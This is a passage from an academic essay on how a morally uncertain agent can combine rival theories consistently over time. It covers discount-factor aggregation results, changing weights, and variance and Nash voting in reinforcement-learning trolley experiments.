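An agent could try to avoid changing weights by averaging the theories' discount factors and using the average forever. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show what goes wrong with an example. Their example concerns a group of people choosing a shared stream of consumption, but the arithmetic is the same for theories. The table puts particular numbers into their example and shows the value of three streams according to three theories that differ only in their discount factors.

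| Well-being in years 1, 2 and 3 | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the agent divides its credence equally between the theory with discount factor 0, on which only the first year matters, and the theory with discount factor 1, on which all years matter equally. Both theories rank the plan 11, 4, 16 above the plan 10, 10, 10. But an agent that uses the average discount factor, 0.5, prefers 10, 10, 10, by 17.5 to 17. This agent is consistent over time, but it follows a plan that both theories rank below the alternative.

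Voting also fails. If the agent has credence 1/3 in each of the three theories, it prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, each time by two votes to one. The theories agree completely about what is good within any one year, so disagreement about discounting is enough to produce a cycle.

Jackson and Yariv prove that every other compromise has the same problem as averaging. Their theorem covers any way of scoring streams for the group, as long as the scores vary smoothly. If the method respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent in their sense, it must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone with a different one. The construction needs at least three periods; with only two, the average rate would work.

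Adding up the members' discounted values respects unanimity, but it makes the group reverse its plans in a particular direction. In another example, Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8.

| Choice | Joint value of the smaller, earlier reward | Joint value of the larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units today or 15 tomorrow | **20** | 19.5 |
| 10 units tomorrow or 15 the day after | 13 | **13.35** |

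The couple would wait for a larger reward if both rewards lay in the future, but not if they could have the smaller one now. Economists call this present bias and often treat it as weakness of will. Here it comes from adding up the preferences of two people who are each consistent. Jackson and Yariv show that the same happens in any weighted sum over people who differ only in their patience, because the more patient members have more influence over comparisons further in the future. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, value t periods away gets a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists have used to describe impulsive behaviour. A person could therefore look impulsive just because she is unsure how much the future matters morally.

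### Consistency over time or treating every date alike

Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups with mixed time preferences must be inconsistent unless one member rules. In the published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), they make the same claim about every method that respects unanimity. Pitis's changing weights seem to contradict them, since the agent follows both theories and keeps to its plan. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, explain how both results can be right. They separate three properties:

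- Time consistency: another name for dynamic consistency.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: at a single date, putting the same first period in front of two futures doesn't change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A weighted sum of theories with different discount factors can't be stationary, as Constantine and Patience show, so it must lack either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes invariance. An agent that gives up invariance can be consistent by changing its weights over time.

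Millner and Heal arrived at Pitis's rule from this direction. In their formula, each person's weight after t periods is proportional to their initial weight times their discount factor raised to the power t. They stated that a weighted sum could be consistent only if the weights followed this formula. Ma (2023), in a correction published under the same title, gave an example showing that the formula is sufficient but not necessary without a further assumption. The survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* likewise represents a decision maker by a sequence of utility functions, one for each date.

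The distinction affects what we can learn from Jackson and Yariv's experiment. Their subjects chose streams of coloured tokens on behalf of other people. The colours stood for dates, and the experimenters imposed discount factors by paying out less for tokens of later colours. About three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made only one-off choices between fixed streams, so the results are strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about consistency. To test consistency, an experimenter would have to let subjects choose, pay out the first period, and then ask them to choose again.

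Millner and Heal also consider which property an agent should give up. They imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A consistent planner gives each sister half and never has to change the split. A time-invariant planner also gives each half, but ten years later finds that Ada has spent most of her share. The past can't be changed, so this planner takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada, who spends them at once. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha.

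They find invariance more plausible as a description of how successive groups of people decide. Suppose a country discovers oil that will last for generations, and some citizens in each generation care much less than others about their descendants. Each generation will probably weigh the opinions of its living members. It probably won't give its impatient members less influence just because impatient people had more influence a century earlier.

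A morally uncertain agent seems closer to the twins, since the same theories are present throughout. The procrastinator's plan is a kind of trade in which the agent follows the play theory on the first day, when play matters most according to that theory, and the work theory afterwards. Restoring equal weights on the second day gives the play theory a second turn, much as Ada collected twice. But a theory doesn't benefit from its past successes as Ada benefited from her money, so fairness is a weaker reason against restoring the weights here. The better reason is that, on every day, the agent scores endless play at 1.00 and a single day of play followed by work at 3.20.

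A theory's verdicts don't determine which weights to use. Someone who is certain of a discounting theory will make the same choices whether she adds up value from a fixed starting date or from the present, since both totals rank her remaining options the same way. Millner and Heal show that changing weights on totals counted from the present are equivalent to constant weights on totals counted from the start. So a discounting theory has an arbitrary unit for each date, and the agent has to decide how the units for different dates are related before she can say that the theory's exchange rate with other theories is fixed.

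### Rule by the first day

Changing the weights makes later decisions follow the first day's priorities, however long ago that was. In the work-and-play example, the weight on work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 every day. By day 11, play has a weight of about 0.001 and work a weight of about 0.35. Suppose a festival that day would be worth 100 units on the play theory, 200 times as much as an ordinary day of play. The agent scores the festival at 0.098 and an ordinary day's work at 0.105, so it goes to work, even though its credence in the play theory is as high as it was at the start.

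Economists met the same problem when they asked how society should weigh the interests of successive generations. In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, Ferejohn and Page showed that Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice, together with a stationarity axiom, give the first generation complete control. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* proves that no rule of Arrow's kind satisfies the stationarity axiom. Under a more suitable version of that axiom, the only possible rule follows the first generation's preferences, uses the second generation's to break ties, and so on in chronological order.

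Pitis remarks that dynamic consistency in a sense means dictatorship by the first period. One could soften this dictatorship by treating each period as a separate decision maker and giving every period's preferences some positive weight. But if there are infinitely many periods, the weights must shrink so that their total stays finite, and the periods after some date will together have too little weight to change anything. The preferences of a group of early periods then determine the outcome, which Pitis considers not much better than dictatorship by the first.

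Treating all days alike also has a drawback, because it can make an agent refuse an improvement that harms no one. If the procrastinator must follow the same rule every day, its best policy is to work every day, which scores 3.00. Playing on the first day only would raise that day's score to 3.20 and leave every later day as well off, but the rule forbids it.

Pitis's compromise, *historical discounting*, lets the influence of past priorities fade. At each step, the agent calculates a theory's new weight as

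η × (old weight × theory's discount factor ÷ overall discount factor) + (1 − η) × current weight.

The last term is the weight the theory would have if the agent started afresh today, and η is a number between 0 and 1. When η is 1, the agent follows its original plan forever. When η is 0, it re-plans from scratch every day.

To test this, Pitis supposes that the agent's preferences change during the first ten steps. The agent gradually stops valuing play as such and comes to value occasional play, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and counts only if the agent hasn't played recently. The value of work stays the same.

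| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the agent eventually abandons its first plan and acts on its new preferences, but it loses almost nothing by the standard of its old ones. On the first day, it would give up at most 0.002 units to prevent this change, compared with up to 0.565 units when η is 0.

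The compromise loses so little value because even the work theory gives little weight to the distant future. At a discount factor of 0.9, the day when the agent starts playing again counts about half a per cent as much as the first day. At 0.999, it would count 95 per cent as much, and abandoning the plan then would be a serious loss. Many moral theories give future people nearly or exactly the same weight as present ones, so historical discounting may help least where the theories disagree most. The result also depends on the overall discount factor, which Pitis's theorem does not determine and which he regards as a normative question.

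Pitis's example also assumes that the agent's preferences will change. An agent whose credences change because it learns something doesn't need this kind of compromise, because its original plan can account for what it might learn.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Even if nobody discounts the future, weights may have to change when an agent serves people with different factual beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes their mind.

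The robot could give the whole cake to whoever predicts the colour correctly. Alice and Bob would then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting the cake would give each only 20. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities ignores the colour, so it can't follow this policy.

| Robot's weights | Who gets the cake | Value Alice expects | Value Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 on Alice | Bob | 0 | 30 |
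| Between 1/3 and 2/3 on Alice | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| More than 2/3 on Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Equal at first, then changing with the colour | Whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of the divisions and could use the colour to break the tie, but one of the parties would still expect no more than 20.

Critch and Russell's theorem concerns Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs. They prove that a policy has this property if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, the robot always chooses the action that maximises the sum over the parties of

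starting weight × probability the party gave to what the robot has observed × party's expected utility.

The robot has to estimate each party's expected utility using that party's beliefs, and the party whose beliefs better predicted the observations gains weight. These predictions take the robot's own actions as given, so no party gains weight by predicting what the robot would do. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 after dividing by their total. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

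To prove this, Critch and Russell imagine a hidden coin toss before the robot acts. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should serve her; if tails, the same holds for Bob. The robot's expected success is then the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect, so the best policies for this imaginary problem are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. The robot would use its observations to work out how the coin landed, and the changing weights are its probabilities for heads and tails. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the robot learns nothing about the coin from its observations, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

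The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each will want at least what it could get without an agreement. Critch also notes that the parties may have reason to trade information. If Alice knows that Bob has glimpsed the cake, she should take his prediction seriously, and might accept a lower weight in return for hearing what he saw.

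The gain from betting on the cake is somewhat illusory. Whatever its colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when they could have had 20 each. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Pitis raises the related worry that such bargains are socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together instead. The loser also has a strong reason to back out once the colour is known. Critch and Russell accept that the arrangement works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after their bets are settled.

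### Are moral theories like Alice and Bob?

The same formula applies to a morally uncertain agent, with theories in place of people. A theory's starting weight is the agent's credence in it multiplied by the exchange rate, and the probability of the evidence given that the theory is true replaces each party's prediction. The result is the sum that an agent maximises when it updates by conditionalisation and keeps a fixed exchange rate. In the earlier case of the new moral argument, news that favours theory 1 leaves the credences in the ratio 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.4. The theories' total weights change only because the credences do, so the agent needs no further rule.

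Critch suggests a similar reading of the theorem, in which the weights are treated as beliefs about which utility function is correct, so that observing the world seems to answer a moral question. He finds this slightly unnatural, because the link between facts and values comes from the imaginary coin. If Alice is right about the colour of a cake, that is no reason to think her desires matter more than Bob's. But the link can be real for a morally uncertain agent. Someone who expects good arguments to favour the true theory, or who trusts an angel's promise that opening a box will do good, has factual expectations that depend on which theory is correct.

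Copying the robot would be a mistake where there is no such link. Suppose a single agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. Theory 1 values cake for Alice as Alice does, and theory 2 values cake for Bob as Bob does. The agent thinks that red and green are equally likely and that the colour has no bearing on morality.

| Policy | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 15 | 15 |
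| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |

The policy that Alice and Bob would both choose is now worse than splitting the cake on both theories. The robot's masters gain from the bet because they disagree about the odds, but this agent has only one set of odds. It would make the error if it evaluated each theory using the factual beliefs of that theory's typical supporters. If one theory's supporters have predicted well, the agent may take that as a sign of good judgement, but it should then adjust its own credence in the theory according to how strong it thinks that evidence is.

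Theories may differ both in how they discount and in what evidence they lead the agent to expect. If theory i has a constant discount factor γᵢ, its weight after t days and evidence e should be proportional to

starting weight × γᵢᵗ × P(e | i).

The agent can recover the effect of the evidence from its present credences, so it doesn't need to remember when it began. But the effect of discounting depends on the starting date. Two procrastinators can have the same credences and face the same choice, yet the one who began planning yesterday will go to work and the one who begins today will play.

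## What did trained agents that vote among moral theories do?

The examples so far assume that the agent already knows each policy's value under each theory. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate those values from experience, which depends on its current behavior. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, were the first to train agents that act on several moral theories at once.

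In these small experiments, the agent moves around a grid one square at a time while a runaway trolley heads for X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits someone else. In some versions the agent can also push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley, or trigger a "doomsday" event that harms a great many people. The two theories are a utilitarianism that counts everyone harmed and a deontology that counts only harm the agent causes.

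| Action | Version of the problem | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | all | −X | 0 |
| Flip the switch, so it hits one person | classic, doomsday | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the switch, so it hits two people | double | −2 | −1 |
| Push the large man | double | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger doomsday | doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Each training episode had its own credences, which stayed fixed throughout, and its own value of X between 1 and 10. A single agent could therefore learn to act under any credences. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran each trained agent on 300 divisions of credence combined with 300 values of X, and mapped its choices.

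Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, for 10 million steps, so we can't tell how much its map depended on chance. When an agent never stabilized, they picked, from 20 maps saved during training, the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. The results show what these rules can do in simple cases, but they are weak evidence of how often a trained agent would behave that way.

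### Voting from a budget

In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network is trained for each theory to maximize choiceworthiness according to that theory. At every step, each network votes for or against each action, and its votes use up a budget that has to last the whole episode. The agent weights each network's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could do better by changing only its own votes. The method is different from the Nash bargaining solution.

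All the networks get the same budget, and credence affects only how much their votes count. Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving more credible theories larger budgets instead, but then the result can depend on whether a theory is counted as one or several. Suppose a vote of size v costs v², each network's budget equals the credence in its theory, and the agent has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian network can buy a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and the deontological network one of √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so the agent flips the switch. If we split deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, their networks can together buy 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, and the agent does nothing.

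In the classic problem, the stakes had no effect on the outcome of Nash voting. Each network had only one decision to influence, so it put its whole voting budget into its preferred action whether X was 2 or 10, and the theory with more credence always won.

When two trolley problems shared one budget, and the networks had no advance information about the second X, the first decision became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. If little was at stake in the first problem, it made sense to save votes for the second. A shared budget can also let the less credible theory win. Suppose the theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the network for the more credible theory spends half its budget on each problem, which gives it a weighted vote of 0.3 each time. The other network can then win one problem by spending its whole budget there, for a weighted vote of 0.4.

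Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In the double problem, utilitarianism ranks pushing the man highest and deontology ranks doing nothing highest. Flipping the switch is nearly as good as the best option on both theories when X is large, but the agent never flipped it, apart from minor artefacts in the map. Each network had learned to put all its votes on its preferred option, so the stronger one won. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the networks without a fixed opponent, sometimes replacing deontology with a version that had different preferences. The agent then occasionally flipped the switch, which suggests that the networks had failed to compromise partly because they could predict their opponent so well.

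A budget makes the agent's choices depend on its past, since an agent that has used most of one theory's votes may choose differently in an otherwise identical situation. This violates separability, as contracts between theories do, but without any guarantee that the result will be efficient. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can produce results that are worse according to every theory, because Nash equilibria often are. They also worry that one network might steer the agent into situations where the other has to use many votes, though they didn't test this. Training was completely unstable when they put two double problems in a row, a test that would have shown whether the networks could trade one decision for another.

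### Voting by variance

*Variance voting* takes the choice of votes away from the networks. The agent calculates a score for each action a in state s,

Σᵢ pᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / √(σᵢ² + ε),

and takes the action with the highest score. Here pᵢ is its credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness it can expect on that theory if it takes the action and then follows its usual policy. The mean of Qᵢ over the available actions is μᵢ(s). The variance of Qᵢ over those actions, averaged over all the states the agent visits, is σᵢ². The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions everywhere.

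Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting. They assume that each network must vote in line with its theory's true values, that each vote uses an amount of the network's budget equal to the vote's square, and that the sequence of states is fixed. The formula then gives the votes that use up the budget. Because the budget covers the whole episode, the formula averages the variance over states instead of equalising it in each one. A theory can therefore have more influence in states where more is at stake.

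We can simplify the classic trolley problem to one choice between switching and doing nothing. With X people on the track, the options differ by X − 1 on utilitarianism and by 1 on deontology. When X ranges from 1 to 10, σ is about 2.6 on utilitarianism and 0.5 on deontology, so one utilitarian unit is worth 0.19 deontological units. With equal credences, the agent should switch if there are at least seven people on the track. The trained agent, which had to walk to the switch, was also more willing to flip it as X rose.

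Variance voting also led to the compromise of flipping the switch. By similar arithmetic, a utilitarian unit in the double problem is worth 0.74 deontological units. If X is 6 and the credences are equal, the combined values are −4.7 for pushing the man, −2.5 for flipping the switch and −4.5 for doing nothing. The trained agent flipped the switch whenever its credences in the two theories were fairly close, and did so more readily as X increased.

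The agent never took the doomsday action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. Doomsday increases the variance much more under utilitarianism than under deontology, so utilitarianism loses influence over the choice between the other two options. The same simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be, and what would happen if the designer kept the original two options but trained the agent with as many as 100 people on the track.

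| Training conditions | Value of one utilitarian unit in deontological units | People needed before the agent switches, at equal credences |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, X from 1 to 10 | 0.19 | 7 |
| Doomsday added, X from 1 to 10 | 0.032 | 33 |
| Two options, X from 1 to 100 | 0.017 | 59 |

So two agents with the same credences could choose differently between the same two options in the same trolley problem because one had trained on larger disasters.

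The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting, since neither network would gain by voting against an action that the other would never support. Ecoffet and Lehman note that one could delete doomsday before calculating the variances, because it is worse on both theories. But the action would have to stay if the agent had even slight credence in a third theory that favoured it.

The doomsday result shows that an agent's exchange rate depends on its training environment, but not that the agent reverses its plan partway through an episode. Abdullah, who normalised over each day's grant proposals, reversed his plan when one was withdrawn. A trained variance-voting agent keeps the same σ in every state, so losing an option during an episode would not change its exchange rate. It would have Abdullah's problem only if it kept learning while it acted.

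### Lying to the guard

Another experiment involved two decisions in sequence. A guard protected the large man, and the agent could push the man only after lying to the guard. The lie was morally neutral under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology, though much less wrong than pushing the man. One version of the agent often lied and then didn't push, which was worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

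This agent had learned each theory's values by Q-learning, a standard method based on the Bellman equation, which values an action partly by the highest value available in the next state. An agent with only one reward function can take the action with that highest value next. When several theories share control, the highest value on one theory may come from an action that the agent won't take. Researchers who study systems with several learners call the mistake of counting on that value the *illusion of control*.

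Suppose the penalty under deontology is 0.5 units for lying and 4 for pushing, there are four people on the track, and the agent gives both theories equal weight at face value.

| Decision | Gain on utilitarianism | Loss on deontology | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to lie, if each theory assumes control of the next step | 3 | 0.5 | Lie |
| Whether to push, after lying | 3 | 4 | Don't push |
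| Whether to lie, given that the agent won't push | 0 | 0.5 | Don't lie |

The utilitarian value of lying includes the net three lives that pushing would save, while the deontological value leaves out the cost of pushing. The agent therefore lies based on two incompatible predictions, one that it will push next and one that it won't.

Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this with a version of SARSA, which replaces the highest value in the next state with the value of the action that the joint policy takes there. Utilitarianism's value estimates then no longer count a push that deontology will block. The corrected agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, and they attribute these cases to imprecise training where the options were nearly tied. Nash voting also avoided the problem, except when they deducted the square of each vote from the theory's budget.

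The agent trained by Q-learning resembles a naive chooser, who treats every later path as open, and the corrected agent resembles a sophisticated one. The corrected agent can still lie when that is useful. With six people on the track, lying and pushing carries a total penalty of 5.5 units and doing nothing carries a penalty of 6, so the agent lies and pushes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish actions that are locally good or bad, judged by their own reward, from actions that are right because they belong to the best policy. The lie here is locally bad but belongs to the best policy.

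### A loop between the policy and the exchange rate

Variance voting is circular because the agent's policy determines which states it visits, those states determine the average variances, the variances determine how much weight each theory gets, and those weights determine the policy.

If the variances settle, the loop does no harm, because each theory then has a constant weight and the agent learns the same behaviour as it would from a single reward function that sums the weighted rewards. If the credences are also fixed and the theories share a discount factor, the agent is as consistent as one with a fixed exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided conflicting discount rates by not discounting.

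The variances settled in the two researchers' experiments, but the researchers also constructed a case in which the variances can't settle. An agent with credence 0.5 in each theory starts by going left or right. Going left is worth 0 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2, while going right is worth 100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. After either move, the agent makes one more choice, between two actions that both theories rank the same way.

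| Choice | Difference on theory 1 | Difference on theory 2 | Variance on theory 1 | Variance on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| After going left | 4 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| After going right | 20 | 4 | 100 | 4 |

Suppose the agent's current policy is to go left. It visits the start and the left-hand place equally often, so its average variance is (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252 on theory 1 and (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300 on theory 2. The score for going left is then

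0.5 × (−50)/√1,252 + 0.5 × 50/√1,300 ≈ −0.013,

and the score for going right is +0.013. Theory 1 has the smaller variance, so it has slightly more influence, and the agent switches to going right. But once it goes right, the variances swap, theory 2 has more influence, and the agent switches back. More training cannot end the cycle. If we stop training, the agent keeps whichever policy it happens to have at the time.

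As a remedy, Ecoffet and Lehman propose letting the agent randomise. If it goes left half the time, both theories have an average variance of (2,500 + 52)/2 = 1,276 and the vote is tied. This balance is stable because going left more often would give theory 1 more influence and push the agent back towards the right. They outline, but didn't build, an algorithm called Variance-PG that would gradually adjust the probabilities towards such a balance. They conjecture that with perfect training it would always settle.

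A simpler remedy would be to measure the variances once and then freeze them. The weights would no longer change with the policy, and whatever their values, the agent would have an ordinary reward function. Its choices would stop changing, but they would still depend on when the designer took the measurement.

The loop also matters when the agent's credences change. Ecoffet and Lehman designed their agents so that a developer could change the credences without retraining. Because the policy depends on the credences, the agents estimate the variances separately for each set of credences. New credences can therefore change the exchange rate. If the agent in the example has credence 0.6 in theory 2, it goes left, and a unit on theory 1 is worth 1.02 units on theory 2. If it has credence 0.6 in theory 1, it goes right, and the rate is 0.98.

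This difference is small, but it could be larger in other environments, and plans are sure to stay consistent only if the rate is constant. An agent that learned something during an episode might abandon a plan that had already accounted for that possibility. The experiments couldn't show whether this happens, because credences never changed within an episode and the agents learned their values assuming they never would. Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their own credences to future research.

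### Later systems

Several more recent projects train agents on moral theories without combining them. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, with separate lines of reasoning for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Each training session covers only one of these frameworks, and each scenario is a single decision, so consistency over time doesn't come up.

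*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a repeated game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In one method, taken from Tennant and colleagues, the agent receives its payoff from the game plus a moral reward for each action. In a variant, the moral reward instead comes from another language model, which scores the agent's reasoning partly for consistency with deontology. Neither method combines rival moral theories. The paper tests whether the trained agents withstand attacks that give them a different persona, but not whether they keep to their own plans.

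*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compares whole policies under several moral theories, but its system plans from a model that people give it and does not learn.

The closest successor to the 2021 experiments is AMULED, which Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) present in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They train an agent on an ordinary task, then describe each situation to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and ask it to answer five times, once each from the perspective of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice ethics. Each answer divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. AMULED combines the five answers, giving less weight to those that conflict with the rest, and uses the result to reward the agent for each action. A penalty limits how far the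 agent moves from what it originally learned.

In one task, the agent crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. The moral feedback greatly improved its behaviour, though a handwritten reward worked better. The language model sometimes recommended stepping on a square with a sleeping baby even when an equally short route avoided it. In the other task, the agent drives on a five-lane road and should rescue elderly women stranded in traffic without hitting other cars. It rescued more women than an agent trained on simulated human feedback, which rescued about ten. AMULED's way of combining the answers did better on most measures than majority voting or taking the average or highest belief, but not on avoiding lane changes.

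AMULED combines the theories separately for each action, and the agent then learns to maximise the total reward over the whole task. In the milk task, the language model's instructions are to focus on "the immediate impact of each move". The agent can still take later effects into account, because the learning algorithm adds up the later rewards. However, Dubey and colleagues say that AMULED does worse than a well-designed reward on long spatial tasks because language models lack long-term planning. They counted babies, rescues and collisions but did not test consistency over time, for example by checking whether the agent would change its route after losing an option it had not planned to use.

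One reason to expect AMULED's agent to be consistent is that it maximises a single reward function, but it could consistently follow a plan that is worse on every theory. Since each answer's beliefs always add up to 1, they can't reflect that one decision matters ten times as much as another on a given theory. In Tarsney's example, three votes lead to an outcome that is worse on every theory. The theory with the most at stake in each vote disagrees with the other two, so AMULED would give it less weight in that vote, and the agent would probably side with the majority each time.

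## Should the rule choose actions, policies or trajectories?

An agent can combine its theories' verdicts on each action as the choice comes up, on whole policies at the outset, or on each trajectory that a policy might produce. The three approaches give the same result if the agent uses a fixed exchange rate between theories and each theory's value is a sum of rewards from separate steps. The agent then only adds values across theories, steps and chance events (weighted by probability), and the order of addition doesn't change the total. The choice of approach matters for rules that do something other than add, such as voting, normalising over a menu or multiplying gains.

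*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for engineers whose systems share a resource among people. In its example, a controller allocates a task between two people, twice. Each time, it can give the whole task to one person, at a cost of 10 to that person and nothing to the other, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. The goal is to keep the larger of the two people's costs as low as possible. The controller can apply this goal to the costs at each stage or to the total costs, and can use either expected or actual costs.

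| Plan | Each stage, expected costs | Each stage, actual costs | Total, expected costs | Total, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| Person 1, then person 2 | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Toss a coin each time | **10** | 20 | **10** | 15 |

The first two columns add the larger cost at each stage, and the columns for actual costs average over the coin tosses. In the last column, for example, the larger cost is 20 half the time, when the same person gets both tasks, and 10 otherwise.

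If two moral theories replace the two people, the first two columns show them combined action by action, the third over policies, and the fourth over trajectories. An agent that judges actual costs at each stage splits the task both times, at a cost of 16 on each theory. Taking turns would cost only 10 on each, so the agent violates plan dominance.

Hall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a bus operator dividing spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week, with the aim of helping whichever zone gained less. When they compared each zone's benefits over the whole week, the other methods Pareto dominated the method of judging each day's actual benefits separately.

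### The case for choosing actions

An agent that combines theories action by action needs to know only its credences and its current options. It can respond immediately to a new argument or a new option, and it respects separability because it never considers the past.

It also has far less to calculate. A problem with 243 states and 6 actions, the size of one discussed below, has 1,458 pairs of a state and an action, but 6²⁴³, or about 10¹⁸⁹, policies that never randomise. An agent with a single reward function can find the best policy by using the Bellman equation to repeatedly update the values of those 1,458 pairs.

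These are strong practical reasons, but an agent needs a fixed exchange rate to get all these benefits without the failures described earlier.

### Expected totals or actual outcomes

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows the difference between choosing policies and choosing trajectories. The agent has equal credence in two theories, and the fallback is worth 0 on both. The result of option a depends on a coin toss, while option b always leads to the same result. Each pair of numbers gives the value on theory 1, then theory 2.

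| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected values | Product of expected values | Average product of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | **2.25** | 2 |
| b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the agent multiplies the expected values, it prefers a, because a gives both theories the same expected value. If it multiplies the values in each outcome and then takes the average, it is indifferent, because every outcome gives one theory 2 and the other 1.

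Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to pursue several goals at once, make the same distinction. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines two criteria. Under *scalarised expected returns*, the agent averages its total reward for each goal and then applies its rule to the averages. Under *expected scalarised returns*, it applies the rule to the totals in each outcome and then averages the results. According to the guide, researchers in this field mostly use the first criterion, while game theorists mostly use the second.

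According to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), scoring each outcome suits problems like choosing a patient's treatment, where a cure may come with side effects. Each patient cares about her own result, not the average over all patients. Scoring the average outcome suits a policy that will run many times.

A moral theory that values risky policies by their expected value does so even for a gamble that happens only once. So if a morally uncertain agent wants to respect such a theory, having only one life to lead is no reason to score outcomes instead of using expected values.

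### The case for choosing trajectories

A better reason to score outcomes comes from the case of a donor who must divide her money between two charities, each favoured by one theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt objected that the Nash rule makes her indifferent between splitting the money equally and tossing a coin for all of it. If she applies the rule to outcomes, she prefers to split, because an equal split always has a product of 0.25 and a toss always ends with a product of 0. She also has no reason to keep tossing, because a toss is now worth the average of its results.

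Many moral theories also judge what actually happens. A woman who breaks a promise to repay a loan wrongs the lender and may then owe him an apology or compensation. A theory that accounts for this has to score whole courses of events, because the same payment can be a gift in one and a loan repayment in another.

However, this is a reason for each theory to score trajectories, not for the agent to combine theories trajectory by trajectory. The agent can average each theory's scores over the trajectories that a policy might produce, and only then combine the theories. To act on the result, it has to include the promise in the state.

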